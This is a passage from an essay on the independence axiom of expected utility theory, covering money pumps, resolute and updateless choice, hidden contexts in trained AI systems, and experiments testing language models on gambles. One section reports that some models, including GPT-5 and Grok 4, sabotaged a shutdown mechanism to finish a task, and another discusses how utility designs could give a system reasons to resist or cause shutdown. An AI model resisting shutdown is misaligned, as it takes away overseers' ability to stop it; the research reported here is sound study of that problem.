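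The Allais choices need a separate argument, because someone could make both of them while being indifferent between the million and the 10/11 chance of $5 million. Gustafsson had used a sequential-dominance argument for this purpose in 2020. Suppose a fair coin decides which lottery the agent receives:

- On heads, it gets an 11 percent chance of $1 million, and can pay a small fee to swap this for a 10 percent chance of $5 million.
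- On tails, it gets the original Allais gamble, and can pay a small fee to swap this for a sure million.

Someone with the Allais preferences swaps whether the coin lands heads or tails. Before the toss, swapping on either result offers the same chances as never swapping (a 5 percent chance of $5 million, a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing), minus the fees. The book turns this into a money pump by adding an offer before the toss to rule out the later swaps for a smaller fee. A sophisticated agent accepts and ends up worse off in every state.

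The argument relies only on the principle that a lottery gets worse if we replace each prize with an equally likely but worse one, so it doesn't assume that risk aversion is irrational. Buchak, who defends the Allais choices, accepts a stronger principle.

However, Gustafsson also assumes that whether a choice is rational at a point in a decision tree doesn't depend on parts the agent can no longer reach. This is close to the consequentialism that Machina rejects. A resolute agent keeps its sure million, pays no fee and turns down the swap. The money-pump argument therefore fails unless something is wrong with being resolute.

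### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson objects that an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. If one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn and the agent prefers the gamble all things considered, then taking the million is irrational. The plan was better than its alternatives before the draw, but those alternatives are no longer available, and the agent now has to choose between the million and a gamble it prefers.

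A resolute agent might instead change its preferences when it adopts a plan, so that it later wants the million. Gustafsson answers that having to give up preferences to escape exploitation counts against those preferences. The agent might also make itself unable to depart from the plan. But the ability to bind itself is an additional option that belongs in the decision tree and can have a price. If the price is high enough, the agent won't pay it and faces the original problem again. Thornley likewise argues that resolute agents either act against their preferences or replace them.

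This leaves agents who care about keeping to their plans, or about what they could have had. For them, "a million, as planned" may be better than "a gamble, against the plan". Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about either for its own sake, because merely having made a plan gives no reason to follow it, and a chance that has passed is a sunk cost.

Gustafsson admits that this restricts what people may rationally care about, which purely formal decision theory does not do. The dispute therefore returns to the question that divided Broome from Baccelli and Mongin. The mother can say what she cares about, and most people would find it reasonable. It is much harder to say why someone who wants only money should turn down a gamble on ticket 5 because ticket 50 would have paid a million. But Machina's opponents need a reason to call this preference irrational, and the money pump argument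 doesn't provide one, because an agent with this preference doesn't pay the fee.

*On The Independence Axiom* replies to Thornley that someone who maximizes the long-run growth of wealth wants the same thing at every point, and so neither acts against their preferences nor changes them. Another commenter pointed out that this doesn't show growth maximizers are resolute in the relevant sense, which would require a case where their plan conflicts with what they would choose by considering only what lies ahead. Agents who obey the independence axiom also stick to their plans, because they never want to depart from them.

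### Which preferences set the standard

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the money-pump argument fails even if it is only about instrumental rationality, which requires only that people pursue their ends well. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), she therefore asks which of an agent's attitudes define its ends.

If the ends include getting the lotteries the agent prefers, what the agent should do depends on which lotteries count. If only those still available count, the agent is right to gamble on tickets 1 to 11 and isn't at fault for failing to carry out its earlier plan. If those available at the start count, the agent is right to take the million, and it doesn't matter that it would otherwise prefer to gamble. Hammond's argument requires both principles, but Thoma finds no single standard that supports both.

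Thoma adds that if preferences among lotteries are ends in themselves, we can't defend even much weaker principles. Someone who valued certainty enough for its own sake might choose a sure $50 over a coin toss between $60 and $70. This makes them worse off whatever happens, but it gives them the certainty they want. To call this a mistake, we have to assume that only outcomes matter in the end and that lotteries are means to them.

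On that assumption, the agent who pays the fee does make a mistake, because it ends up with less money in every state. But the agent then no longer has to satisfy its preferences between lotteries. Thoma's example is a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies and can give up 40 of them for a coin toss that may win 100. Its desire for cookies doesn't settle whether it should accept, so either choice is rational. Similarly, the agent in the ticket draw may take the million even though it prefers the gamble, or it may keep the fee and gamble later. Both choices avoid the sure loss, and neither requires the agent to adopt separable preferences.

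Teddy Seidenfeld had defended such agents differently, arguing that the better course isn't available to someone who knows they will gamble. Thoma replies that the course is unavailable only because the agent insists on following their later preference, and that this insistence itself needs a defence.

Thoma's argument is persuasive against the claim that a sure loss proves the axiom. Its weak point is that it treats preferences among lotteries as something an agent may override whenever they lead to trouble. If the agent can rationally choose either way on tickets 1 to 11, we can no longer use a theory that assigns the agent r(p) = p² to predict that choice.

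Resolute choice also strengthens an objection to Buchak's theory. Thoma argues in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that, under this theory, someone who considers all of life's gambles together will accept nearly every favourable one. A resolute agent avoids the sure loss by judging each choice as part of a larger plan, and there is no obvious reason to limit that plan to the two stages of one draw.

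If an agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money plans to take ten thousand of the bets that Samuelson's colleague refused, each bet adds about $49 to the plan's value. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities values each bet at $50. The more of life the plan covers, the closer the two agents' valuations become, so Thoma concludes that risk-weighted expected utility theory offers no true alternative to expected utility theory.

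### Agents who still care about other branches

Researchers who study the decision theory of AI systems came to doubt consequentialism for separate reasons. In a 2022 comment on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, Scott Garrabrant argues that every argument for expected utility he knows assumes that agents who observe something stop caring about the possible worlds in which they would have observed something else. He thinks an agent that reflected on its own design would reject this assumption and be updateless, meaning it would choose one policy for all possible observations and follow it whatever it observed. Such an agent still cares about branches that observation has ruled out, so it has no reason to judge each branch separately.

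The idea grew partly out of a 2009 post by Wei Dai, *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. In its example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. One of the vaccines works, but you don't know which. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. If you want at least one of you to be protected, C is the best choice. The value of getting vaccine A therefore depends on what the other person gets.

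This violates independence if we treat "I am the original" as a state. But both people exist, so Samuelson's point that only one possibility can occur doesn't apply. The two vaccines complement each other like a left and a right shoe. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov extended the claim to every kind of uncertainty, arguing that agents in different possible worlds could in effect trade with each other. This idea is much more controversial, and others in the discussion rejected it.

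In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it pays you $10,000 if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Someone who considers only what can still happen will refuse. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that was best before the toss, and the policy of paying has an average return of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950.

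The updateless agent here violates consequentialism but not the independence axiom, because it picks the policy with the highest expected payoff. Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory also used expected utility, partly as a placeholder. An updateless agent can add up the value of its branches, or it can care about how the branches relate to each other, as the mother does. Either way, it can carry out its plan without paying anyone to enforce it.

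## Describing a learned agent with unmodelled states

Training adjusts an AI system's numerical parameters, often billions of them, until it does well at its tasks, and this process determines how the system makes choices. Nobody decides whether it will calculate expected utilities, as an engineer could when writing a program by hand. An observer who wants to know whether the independence axiom describes such a system has to judge from its choices, usually without knowing everything that influenced them.

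### Three claims about utility

Someone who calls an AI system an expected utility maximizer could mean any of these things:

- The system calculates expected utilities internally and takes the option with the largest.
- Its behaviour is optimal for some utility function over complete histories, which record everything it observes and does.
- Its choices fit some utility function over outcomes that the observer listed in advance, such as sums of money.

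An observer can't tell from choices alone whether the system calculates anything, because a program that looked up its decisions in a table could behave the same way.

Every agent maximizes the expected value of some utility function over complete histories. One such function assigns 1 to every history that the rule the agent follows can produce, and 0 to all others. Following the rule then has an expected utility of 1, the maximum possible. For example, a creature that just twitches maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to its own twitches. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that starts from the observation that such a function always exists.

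Suppose a system makes the common-ratio choices, taking a sure 3,000 over an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but a 20 percent chance of 4,000 over a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Each history includes the options offered and the choice made, so we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the system chose as it did, whatever the lottery then paid. This extreme form of redescription removes the contradiction with expected utility, but we can write down the function only after seeing the choices, and it doesn't predict what the system will do with a new pair of lotteries.

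If the observer lists only 0, 3,000 and 4,000 as outcomes, the choices again contradict the independence axiom, so a claim about listed outcomes can be tested and found false. Whether the axiom holds then depends on the list. For example, someone who wants to play a piece of music from beginning to end cares about a sequence of events, which a list of snapshots of the world would leave out. But as with other redescriptions, the test is informative only if the listed outcomes can recur in many different choices.

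### The common-ratio choices with a hidden context

A system can fail the test for listed outcomes even though it obeys the independence axiom at every moment. Suppose its choices depend on whether it is in a cautious or a bold condition, which the observer doesn't know about. This is a hidden context, a variable that influences an agent's choices and is missing from the observer's description of them. In both contexts, nothing has a utility of 0 and 4,000 has a utility of 1. The utility of 3,000 is 0.9 in the cautious context and 0.7 in the bold one, which gives these expected utilities:

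| Context | Sure 3,000 | 80% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.2 |
| Bold | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.2 |

The cautious system takes the safer option in both pairs and the bold system takes the riskier one in both.

Suppose the context makes the system cautious 60 percent of the time, whatever the options are. The observer then sees it take the safer of each pair of options 60 percent of the time. If the context varies at random from one choice to the next, the two violations of independence, the Allais pattern and its reverse, each appear in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 percent of pairs of choices.

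Now suppose that a sure option tends to make the system cautious, so that the context is cautious 90 percent of the time when one of the options is sure and 30 percent of the time otherwise. The system then chooses the safer option 90 percent of the time in the first pair and 30 percent of the time in the second. If each choice has its own random draw of the context, 63 percent of the pairs of choices show the Allais pattern and only 3 percent show the reverse. The majority choice also changes, so under Echenique and Tserenjigmid's majority test this would be a real violation rather than noise.

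In one sense the violation of independence is real. The system has expected utility preferences in each context, but its context depends on the options it is offered. As a whole, it therefore reacts to certainty in the way that Kahneman and Tversky thought people do, and it can lose money as a result. Suppose it holds a ticket that will pay 3,000 if it survives a draw with a 25 percent chance of success. Before the draw nothing on offer is certain, so the system is probably bold and will pay a small fee to replace the 3,000 with an 80 percent chance of 4,000. If it survives the draw and can change back to a sure 3,000, it is probably cautious and will pay another fee to do so. Unless it foresees this change in its preferences, it pays both fees 63 percent of the time when it survives the draw.

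### Random expected utility

The equal shares in the 60 percent case illustrate a general result. In a random expected utility model, the kind that Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer as an account of noisy choice, the agent draws a utility function from a fixed distribution each time it chooses, then picks the option with the highest expected utility. The preferences given by each function satisfy independence, so, leaving ties aside, the agent chooses the mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C exactly as often as it chooses A over B.

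Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that, with finitely many prizes, choice frequencies fit such a model if and only if they meet four conditions. First, mixing every option with the same lottery leaves the frequencies unchanged. Second, adding an option never makes an existing one chosen more often. Third, the agent never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of others on offer. Fourth, the frequencies vary continuously as the proportions in a mixture change.

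Given this result, an observer who suspects a hidden context can test for it by holding the context fixed while changing the lotteries, or by letting a coin set the context independently of the lotteries. In the example, the system takes the safer option every time in both pairs if the observer keeps it cautious, and half the time in both if a fair coin sets its context. If the Allais pattern persists under either treatment, the variable the observer controlled doesn't explain it.

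The experiment is harder when the options themselves affect whether the system is cautious or bold. Making it cautious before it sees the lotteries isn't enough if it then becomes bold because no option has a guaranteed outcome. The observer has to control the system's condition at the moment of choice, which may require changing its internal state.

### Memory, prompts and human judgements

Trained systems have many variables that could act as hidden contexts. A language model's response may depend on earlier parts of the conversation or on the deploying company's instructions, which users may not see. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on language models including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish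 a task. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than when it was in the user's prompt. An observer who recorded only the instruction's wording would have missed its placement, which affected the result.

An agent needs some of its hidden contexts to perform well. Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that an agent that sees only part of its environment can't do well at certain prediction tasks without remembering relevant differences between histories. Suppose the same observation can follow two equally likely histories. After the first, a bet on red wins with probability 0.8 and a bet on black with probability 0.2. After the second, these probabilities are reversed. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, so its shortfall is 0.75w as a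 fraction of the best possible 0.8. If its memory is the same after both histories, it must bet on red equally often in both cases. Its two probabilities of betting wrongly then add up to 1, and its average shortfall is 0.375. Any agent that does better must remember something that distinguishes the histories.

Nayebi also shows that tasks drawn from several regimes favour internal variables that track the current regime. An observer who sees only the agent's latest observation and its response will miss these variables. The theorems apply only to differences that the tasks test, so the observer can't infer from them what else the agent may remember.

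The term "hidden context" comes from research on human judgements. Developers often train language models using a reward model, which learns to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell pointed out in 2023 that these judgements depend on things missing from the data, such as who is judging and by what criterion. They proved that standard training methods then rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility.

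For example, suppose 60 percent of judges have the cautious utilities above, and the rest give 3,000 a utility of only 0.5. Most judges prefer the sure 3,000 to the 80 percent chance of 4,000, so a reward model trained on their comparisons will rank the sure 3,000 higher. But its average utility is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, less than the gamble's 0.8. Average utility is meaningful only if we can compare one judge's utilities with another's, and we can't infer how they compare from the judges' choices, just as we can't infer from choices between acts how utilities compare across states.

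Benavoli and colleagues identify another source of apparent inconsistency. A judge who finds two responses incomparable but has to pick one may pick differently the next time. The judge then looks irrational in the data, but only because the judge was forced to choose.

### Richer descriptions of utility

A modeller who can't find every missing variable can use a description with fewer assumptions. Benavoli and colleagues consider a customer-service agent that must refund a customer, refuse, or ask for the product back. The cost to the company and its compliance with its own policy depend on the price, whether the product is faulty and whether the customer is telling the truth. They let a learning algorithm assign a single number to each act, based on its results in every state, whereas Savage separated probabilities from a state-independent utility. The number can reflect state-dependent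 utility, and even worst-case reasoning, but it doesn't reveal the beliefs behind a choice.

Benavoli and colleagues also apply non-separable preferences to the problem of designing a useful AI system that people can shut down. Suppose a system's utility is the value of its task plus a fixed value for staying on. If the fixed value is positive, the system has a reason to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is negative, the system has a reason to get them to press it. People want the system to shut down if they tell it to and to continue if they don't, so the value of shutting down has to depend on the instruction rather than being fixed. Even then, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh the instruction, so Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction strict priority over any task.

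Strict priority violates continuity but is compatible with independence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when a list of utilities represents them. The agent compares two lotteries by the expectation of the first utility, and uses each later utility only to break ties in all the earlier ones.

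Suppose safety comes first and earnings second. A plan with a 9 percent chance of an accident and average earnings of 1 is better than one with a 10 percent chance and average earnings of 100. If we mix each plan half and half with the same third plan, the difference in accident risk shrinks from one percentage point to half a point, but the mixture with the safer plan is still better. No single number for each outcome can represent this ranking, because no amount of money makes up for any increase in risk.

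To apply the theorem to an agent that acts repeatedly, Shakerinava and colleagues assume that past events don't change how the agent ranks possible futures, except for final events after which nothing matters. The utility of an event e followed by a future τ is then r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ), where r(e) is a list of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix that weights the future. A system that becomes cautious after a loss and bold after a gain violates this assumption. An observer would have to include the loss or gain in the description of the future, or use a different model.

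### Worst-case agents and predictors

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework from AI safety research, gives up the independence axiom. It is meant for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. When such an agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, it judges each policy by its lowest expected value under any of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a first working version for simple repeated choices. In an environment with this kind of uncertainty, the agent had lower worst-case regret (shortfall from the best policy) than standard learning agents.

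An ordinary worst-case agent may abandon its plan when it learns something new. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by keeping a record of what the excluded possibilities were worth. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent receives a fixed payment, on tails, or must choose between f and g, on heads. The payoffs depend on which of two hypotheses is true:

| Hypothesis | Tails | Heads, f | Heads, g |
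|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Second | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Before the toss, the plan to choose f is worth 6 under the first hypothesis and 4 under the second, while the plan to choose g is worth 9 and 1.5 respectively. The plan to choose f is better because its worst value is 4, compared with 1.5 for g. If the coin lands heads and the agent considers only the remaining payoffs, g looks better, because its lowest remaining payoff is 3 and f's is 2. The infra-Bayesian agent instead adds the contribution from tails, which is 5 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, and still chooses f. An observer who knew the payoffs of f and g but not these additions would predict the wrong choice. The additions are a hidden context that allows the agent to carry out its plan.

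The framework also covers environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as its actions. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, agents who take one box receive $990,000 on average and those who take both receive $11,000. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent learns to take one box and does better than agents that use classical decision theories.

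In Newcomb's problem, an observer can't describe "take both boxes" as a fixed lottery, because the odds of finding the million depend on what the predictor expects the agent to do. The observer has to assign lotteries to whole policies before applying the independence axiom.

### Whether capable systems will satisfy the axioms

Some researchers think these complications will matter less as AI improves. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out a "surprisingly simple argument" that highly capable AI systems will behave as if maximizing expected utility. According to this argument, an agent that can't be described this way will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have followed, and a highly capable agent won't do this.

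Training provides a mechanism for this argument. Training that rewards results should weed out systems that pay to swap one thing for another and then pay to swap back, because they will score worse than systems that keep their money. In principle a system could value the swaps themselves, but training would work against that preference too. AI Impacts describes coherence arguments as implying a force for goal-directed behaviour, which is a weaker claim than saying that every capable system will satisfy the axioms.

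In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) disputes the premise that theorems link violations of the axioms to bad strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem are not about losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can lose money for certain, but they concern its degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that every undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, but assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but rely on further assumptions about how agents choose.

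Thornley concentrates on completeness because Gustafsson's money pumps for independence assume it. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. This isn't indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. They might swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and end up worse off than they started.

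They can prevent this by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Thornley proves that, if strict preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee its later choices, this policy never requires it to act against a preference. In the example, the person refuses the second swap. They didn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album, so refusing doesn't go against their preferences. But because the policy makes choices depend on history, an observer who didn't know about the earlier offer might see the same person accept that swap on one occasion and refuse it on another.

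*What do coherence arguments actually prove* quotes a reply from Oliver Habryka, who thought Thornley's essay was wrong. Habryka found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and economically useful system that lacked it. He also objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that well-known theorems about coherent agents didn't count. Thornley answered that the premise is false under either definition. The discussion also raised the more practical point that a system could violate an axiom only in a situation that never comes up, and expected utility would still describe everything it does.

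In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that AI agents maximize expected utility because this is the standard account of pursuing goals well, but doubts that optimization will necessarily produce such agents. The argument that training selects for them seems strongest where training scores the outcomes on the observer's list and the system faces many choices among them. It is weaker for choices that training rarely includes, and it gives no reason to prefer an outside observer's list to the one used in training. If training rewards a system for being cautious whenever a certain option is available, the resulting Allais pattern will raise its score.

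Another objection comes from shard theory, the view that learned values are tendencies that training has strengthened in particular situations and that influence choices most in similar ones. The online essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”* accepts that a capable agent may avoid dominated strategies, but argues that it does so while keeping these changeable values rather than replacing them with a single ranking. The essay quotes a comment by the researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) that utility is a useful "measuring stick" in some situations. It can help someone who values both dogs and diamonds avoid wasting resources that could bring more of either, but using it doesn't give that person one utility function for all situations.

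Critics answer that values that work together consistently will achieve more than conflicting ones, and so will come to dominate. This requires roughly the same values to be active in most situations, which is the point in dispute. The cautious and bold contexts illustrate this disagreement on a small scale. If the contexts occur independently of the options, a random expected utility model fits the system. If the options trigger the contexts, the system can violate independence, however capable it is in each context.

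### Nearly satisfying the axiom

A system that violates independence may still come close enough for expected utility to be a useful approximation. Chambers and Echenique measure how close by a number ε. Suppose A and B are equally good, and we mix A with some lottery C in proportions α and 1 − α. Independence requires the same mixture of B and C to be equally good. Under the relaxed axiom, it is enough that

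αA + (1−α)C ~ α′B + (1−α′)C

for some α′ that differs from α by less than ε.

If this holds for all lotteries over n prizes, and preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, then there are two functions that run from 0 to 1, agree on every certain prize, and always differ by less than n²ε. The first represents the agent's actual preferences, and the second is an expected utility function. An option that maximizes the second is therefore within 2n²ε of the best option, as measured by the first. A companion theorem, which instead measures violations of the principle of compound lotteries, gives a tighter bound of (k − 1)ε for a lottery with k possible prizes.

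Raising the probability from 25 to 27 percent, an adjustment of 0.02, removed the conflict in the common-ratio example. With three prizes, an ε of 0.02 would guarantee a difference of less than 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. This guarantee is loose, since the sure 3,000 and the 80 percent chance of 4,000 differ by only 0.1 in either context of the earlier example.

An ε of 0.02 also isn't enough for all lotteries over these prizes. Under the estimates Chambers and Echenique use, a sure 3,000 is as good as about a 93.7 percent chance of 4,000. Independence would then make a 25 percent chance of 3,000 as good as a 23.4 percent chance of 4,000, but under the estimates it is only as good as a 19.8 percent chance. Closing this gap takes an adjustment of about 0.04, so the theorem's guarantee can't be better than about 0.35. The gap is less than 0.04, which suggests the approximation may be much better than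 the theorem guarantees.

For acts that pay money in different states, Chambers and Echenique obtain a similar result if violations grow more slowly than the stakes. This condition excludes agents who judge acts by their worst expected payoff. Suppose such an agent thinks the chance of rain lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet that pays $10 in rain is worth $3, and so is one that pays $10 in sun, but an even split of the two pays $5 whatever the weather. Under independence the split would also be worth $3, so the violation is $2. If the bets pay $10,000, the violation is $2,000, so it grows in proportion to the stakes.

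These theorems also assume that the agent has a single ranking of its options. The system that chooses the sure 3,000 nine times out of ten, and the 25 percent chance of 3,000 three times out of ten, has no such ranking until the observer holds its context fixed. Within each context, its choices do not violate independence.

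## Tests of the axiom on language models

Since 2025, several teams have given language models the kinds of gambles that economists give people. Most of these experiments test something close to the independence axiom, but not the axiom itself.

### A direct test

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on open models, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, in *Sparks of Rationality*. For independence, they asked a model to choose between two lotteries, then mixed both with the same third lottery and asked again. They scored the share of cases in which the preference stayed the same. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most likely next word, so repeating a question would normally give the same answer. Across model families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied with the axioms more often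 than those that answered at once.

In the sample question, the model chooses between a 67 percent chance of $30 and a 67 percent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise. If the same draw settles both, the first option never pays less, so even an agent who violates independence will usually choose it. The agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, for example, values the options at about $19 and $14.50. The prompt also told the model to maximize its monetary gain, because the test needed lotteries whose order was known in advance. A model that follows this instruction correctly will satisfy the axiom, even if it would have violated it without the instruction.

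Tak and colleagues tested continuity by varying the chance of getting $30 instead of $10 in steps of five percentage points, and checking that the model switched only once between this lottery and a sure $20. This is a sensible check of consistency, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that continuity conditions rule out nothing when there are finitely many options.

Another experiment in *Sparks of Rationality* is more informative about independence. The researchers offered Qwen3 choices between gambles and sure sums without stating a goal, and estimated the sum it treated as equal to each gamble. With reasoning switched on, the model weighted probabilities almost in proportion to their size, and its utility was nearly linear in money. An agent with exactly proportional weights has no common-ratio effect. But this model came close to comparing average payoffs, and any agent that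 always does so satisfies the axiom. The result doesn't show how the model would choose between prizes it can't easily assign a number to.

Most of the models also strongly preferred an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls to one with unknown proportions. This looks like ambiguity aversion that violates the sure-thing principle, but only red balls won a prize, so a model that expected the unknown urn to hold fewer red balls would make the same choice without violating the principle. Distinguishing the two explanations would require offering the models a bet on black as well.

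### Comparing lotteries with their prizes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a lottery's utility equals the average utility of its prizes. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. They generally asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. They used the choice frequencies to estimate a utility for each outcome and for lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gap between a lottery's utility and the average for its prizes was smaller in more capable models. The pattern also held for events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates.

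Independence would hold if the gap were zero for every lottery, but the Allais pattern can occur even when the average gap is small. With the probability weights that Kahneman and Tversky estimated for people in 1992, the average gap for chances of 80, 25 and 20 percent is only about 0.10, on a scale where winning nothing is 0 and winning the prize is 1. Yet these weights produce both of the popular common-ratio choices.

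Mazeika and colleagues derive utilities from how often a model prefers one outcome to another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derive them from trade-offs between lotteries. The two scales can differ even for an agent that always obeys the independence axiom.

### Related tests

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), twelve models chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, without reasoning first. For open models, the researchers read the logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. For closed models, they sampled answers repeatedly.

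The independence condition in this study is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns menus, not mixtures. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two and measured whether the odds of choosing between those two changed. A change from 3:1 to 2:1 would give a score of 2/(1 + 1.5) = 0.8, where 1 means no change. The models almost always ranked portfolios consistently and preferred a higher return with less risk. They did worst when an irrelevant portfolio was added to the menu and when the same portfolio appeared under two labels. All twelve models were risk-averse, but Buchanan and Foster estimated this with a quadratic expected utility formula, which assumes the independence axiom.

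Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, also assumes expected utility and measures how reliably a model follows it. The measure, α, is 0 for random choices and rises as the model picks the best option more consistently. A model with α = 20 picks the better of two options 88 percent of the time when their expected utilities differ by 0.1. Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and on urns like Ellsberg's, while varying the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model samples its answers. Temperature had a detectable effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. A low α could come from random errors or from consistent Allais choices, so it doesn't show whether a model violates independence.

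In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people. They wrote three pairs of gambles, presented them in 324 versions, and collected ten answers to each version from each model. The leading reasoning models usually chose the larger average payoff, and their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect payoff maximizer. The correlations for conversational models were below 0.5.

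Two of the pairs each form half of an Allais problem. One is a choice between a 33 percent chance of $100 and a 34 percent chance of $96, which is Kahneman and Tversky's altered common-consequence pair with the prizes divided by 25. Testing independence would also require the original pair, in which one option is a certain $96.

Ge and colleagues also estimated how each model weights probabilities, but three pairs are too few to estimate this well. Their estimate for GPT-5.1 is 0.81, where 1 means no distortion and lower values mean the model gives small probabilities too much weight. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.14 to 1.22, which excludes the estimate and implies a distortion in the opposite direction.

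### What else can affect the answers

Many models favour an option because of its position or label. GPT-4o, for instance, consistently took a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, but when the choice was between the car and $3,000, it chose whichever option was labelled A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, which is a legitimate preference, and average the two orders to get an even split. Tak and colleagues count an answer that changes with the order as a violation of completeness, so they would treat the same behaviour as a failure of rationality.

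Sampling can create a false common-ratio effect. Buchanan and Foster show that sampling a token is equivalent to adding an independent random error to each option's score and choosing the option with the highest total. Echenique and Tserenjigmid warn that this kind of noise can imitate the effect, even in a model whose scores are proportional to expected utility. Greedy decoding and reading the logits both avoid this problem.

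*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests transitivity, makes the more general point that variable choices are not in themselves irrational. A tester needs a rule for deciding when the answers reveal a preference. One rule is to check whether the majority choice changes, but ten answers are too few when the choice is close. An option that a model chooses 62 percent of the time will fall short of a majority in ten answers about 32 percent of the time.

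Famous problems are another source of error, because models have seen them in training. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models what they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, which pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The average payoff is infinite, but people offer only small sums. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the models gave finite bids, with a median of $10. When the researchers cut the game off after 20 tosses, 26 models bid in line with its average payoff of $21. At least 11 models must therefore have bid more for the shorter game, although it is worse. They had apparently learned how people answer the famous version, but calculated the average payoff of the unfamiliar one.

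Disguising a familiar problem can also make models less accurate. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, found that replacing the standard wording of probability puzzles lowered the performance of eight models by more than 20 percent. Even the choice of numbers may matter. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 counted lists of 30 letters correctly 97 percent of the time but lists of 29 only 17 percent, probably because 30 is more common in text.

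The wording of a sure option can also make a model more likely to choose it. In a sample question from Tak and colleagues, the sure sum is described as "for certain", while the gamble is given as a percentage chance. A model might respond to the phrase rather than the probability, so a tester should sometimes write "100% chance" instead.

Step-by-step reasoning makes a large difference to models' choices. Ku and colleagues report that the choices were almost completely rational with it but noisy without it, and that models without it sometimes ignored probabilities altogether. They distinguish a model's competence from its performance under particular conditions. A violation in a one-letter answer may therefore disappear when the model can calculate before answering. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were also much less sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the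 question concerned gains or losses.

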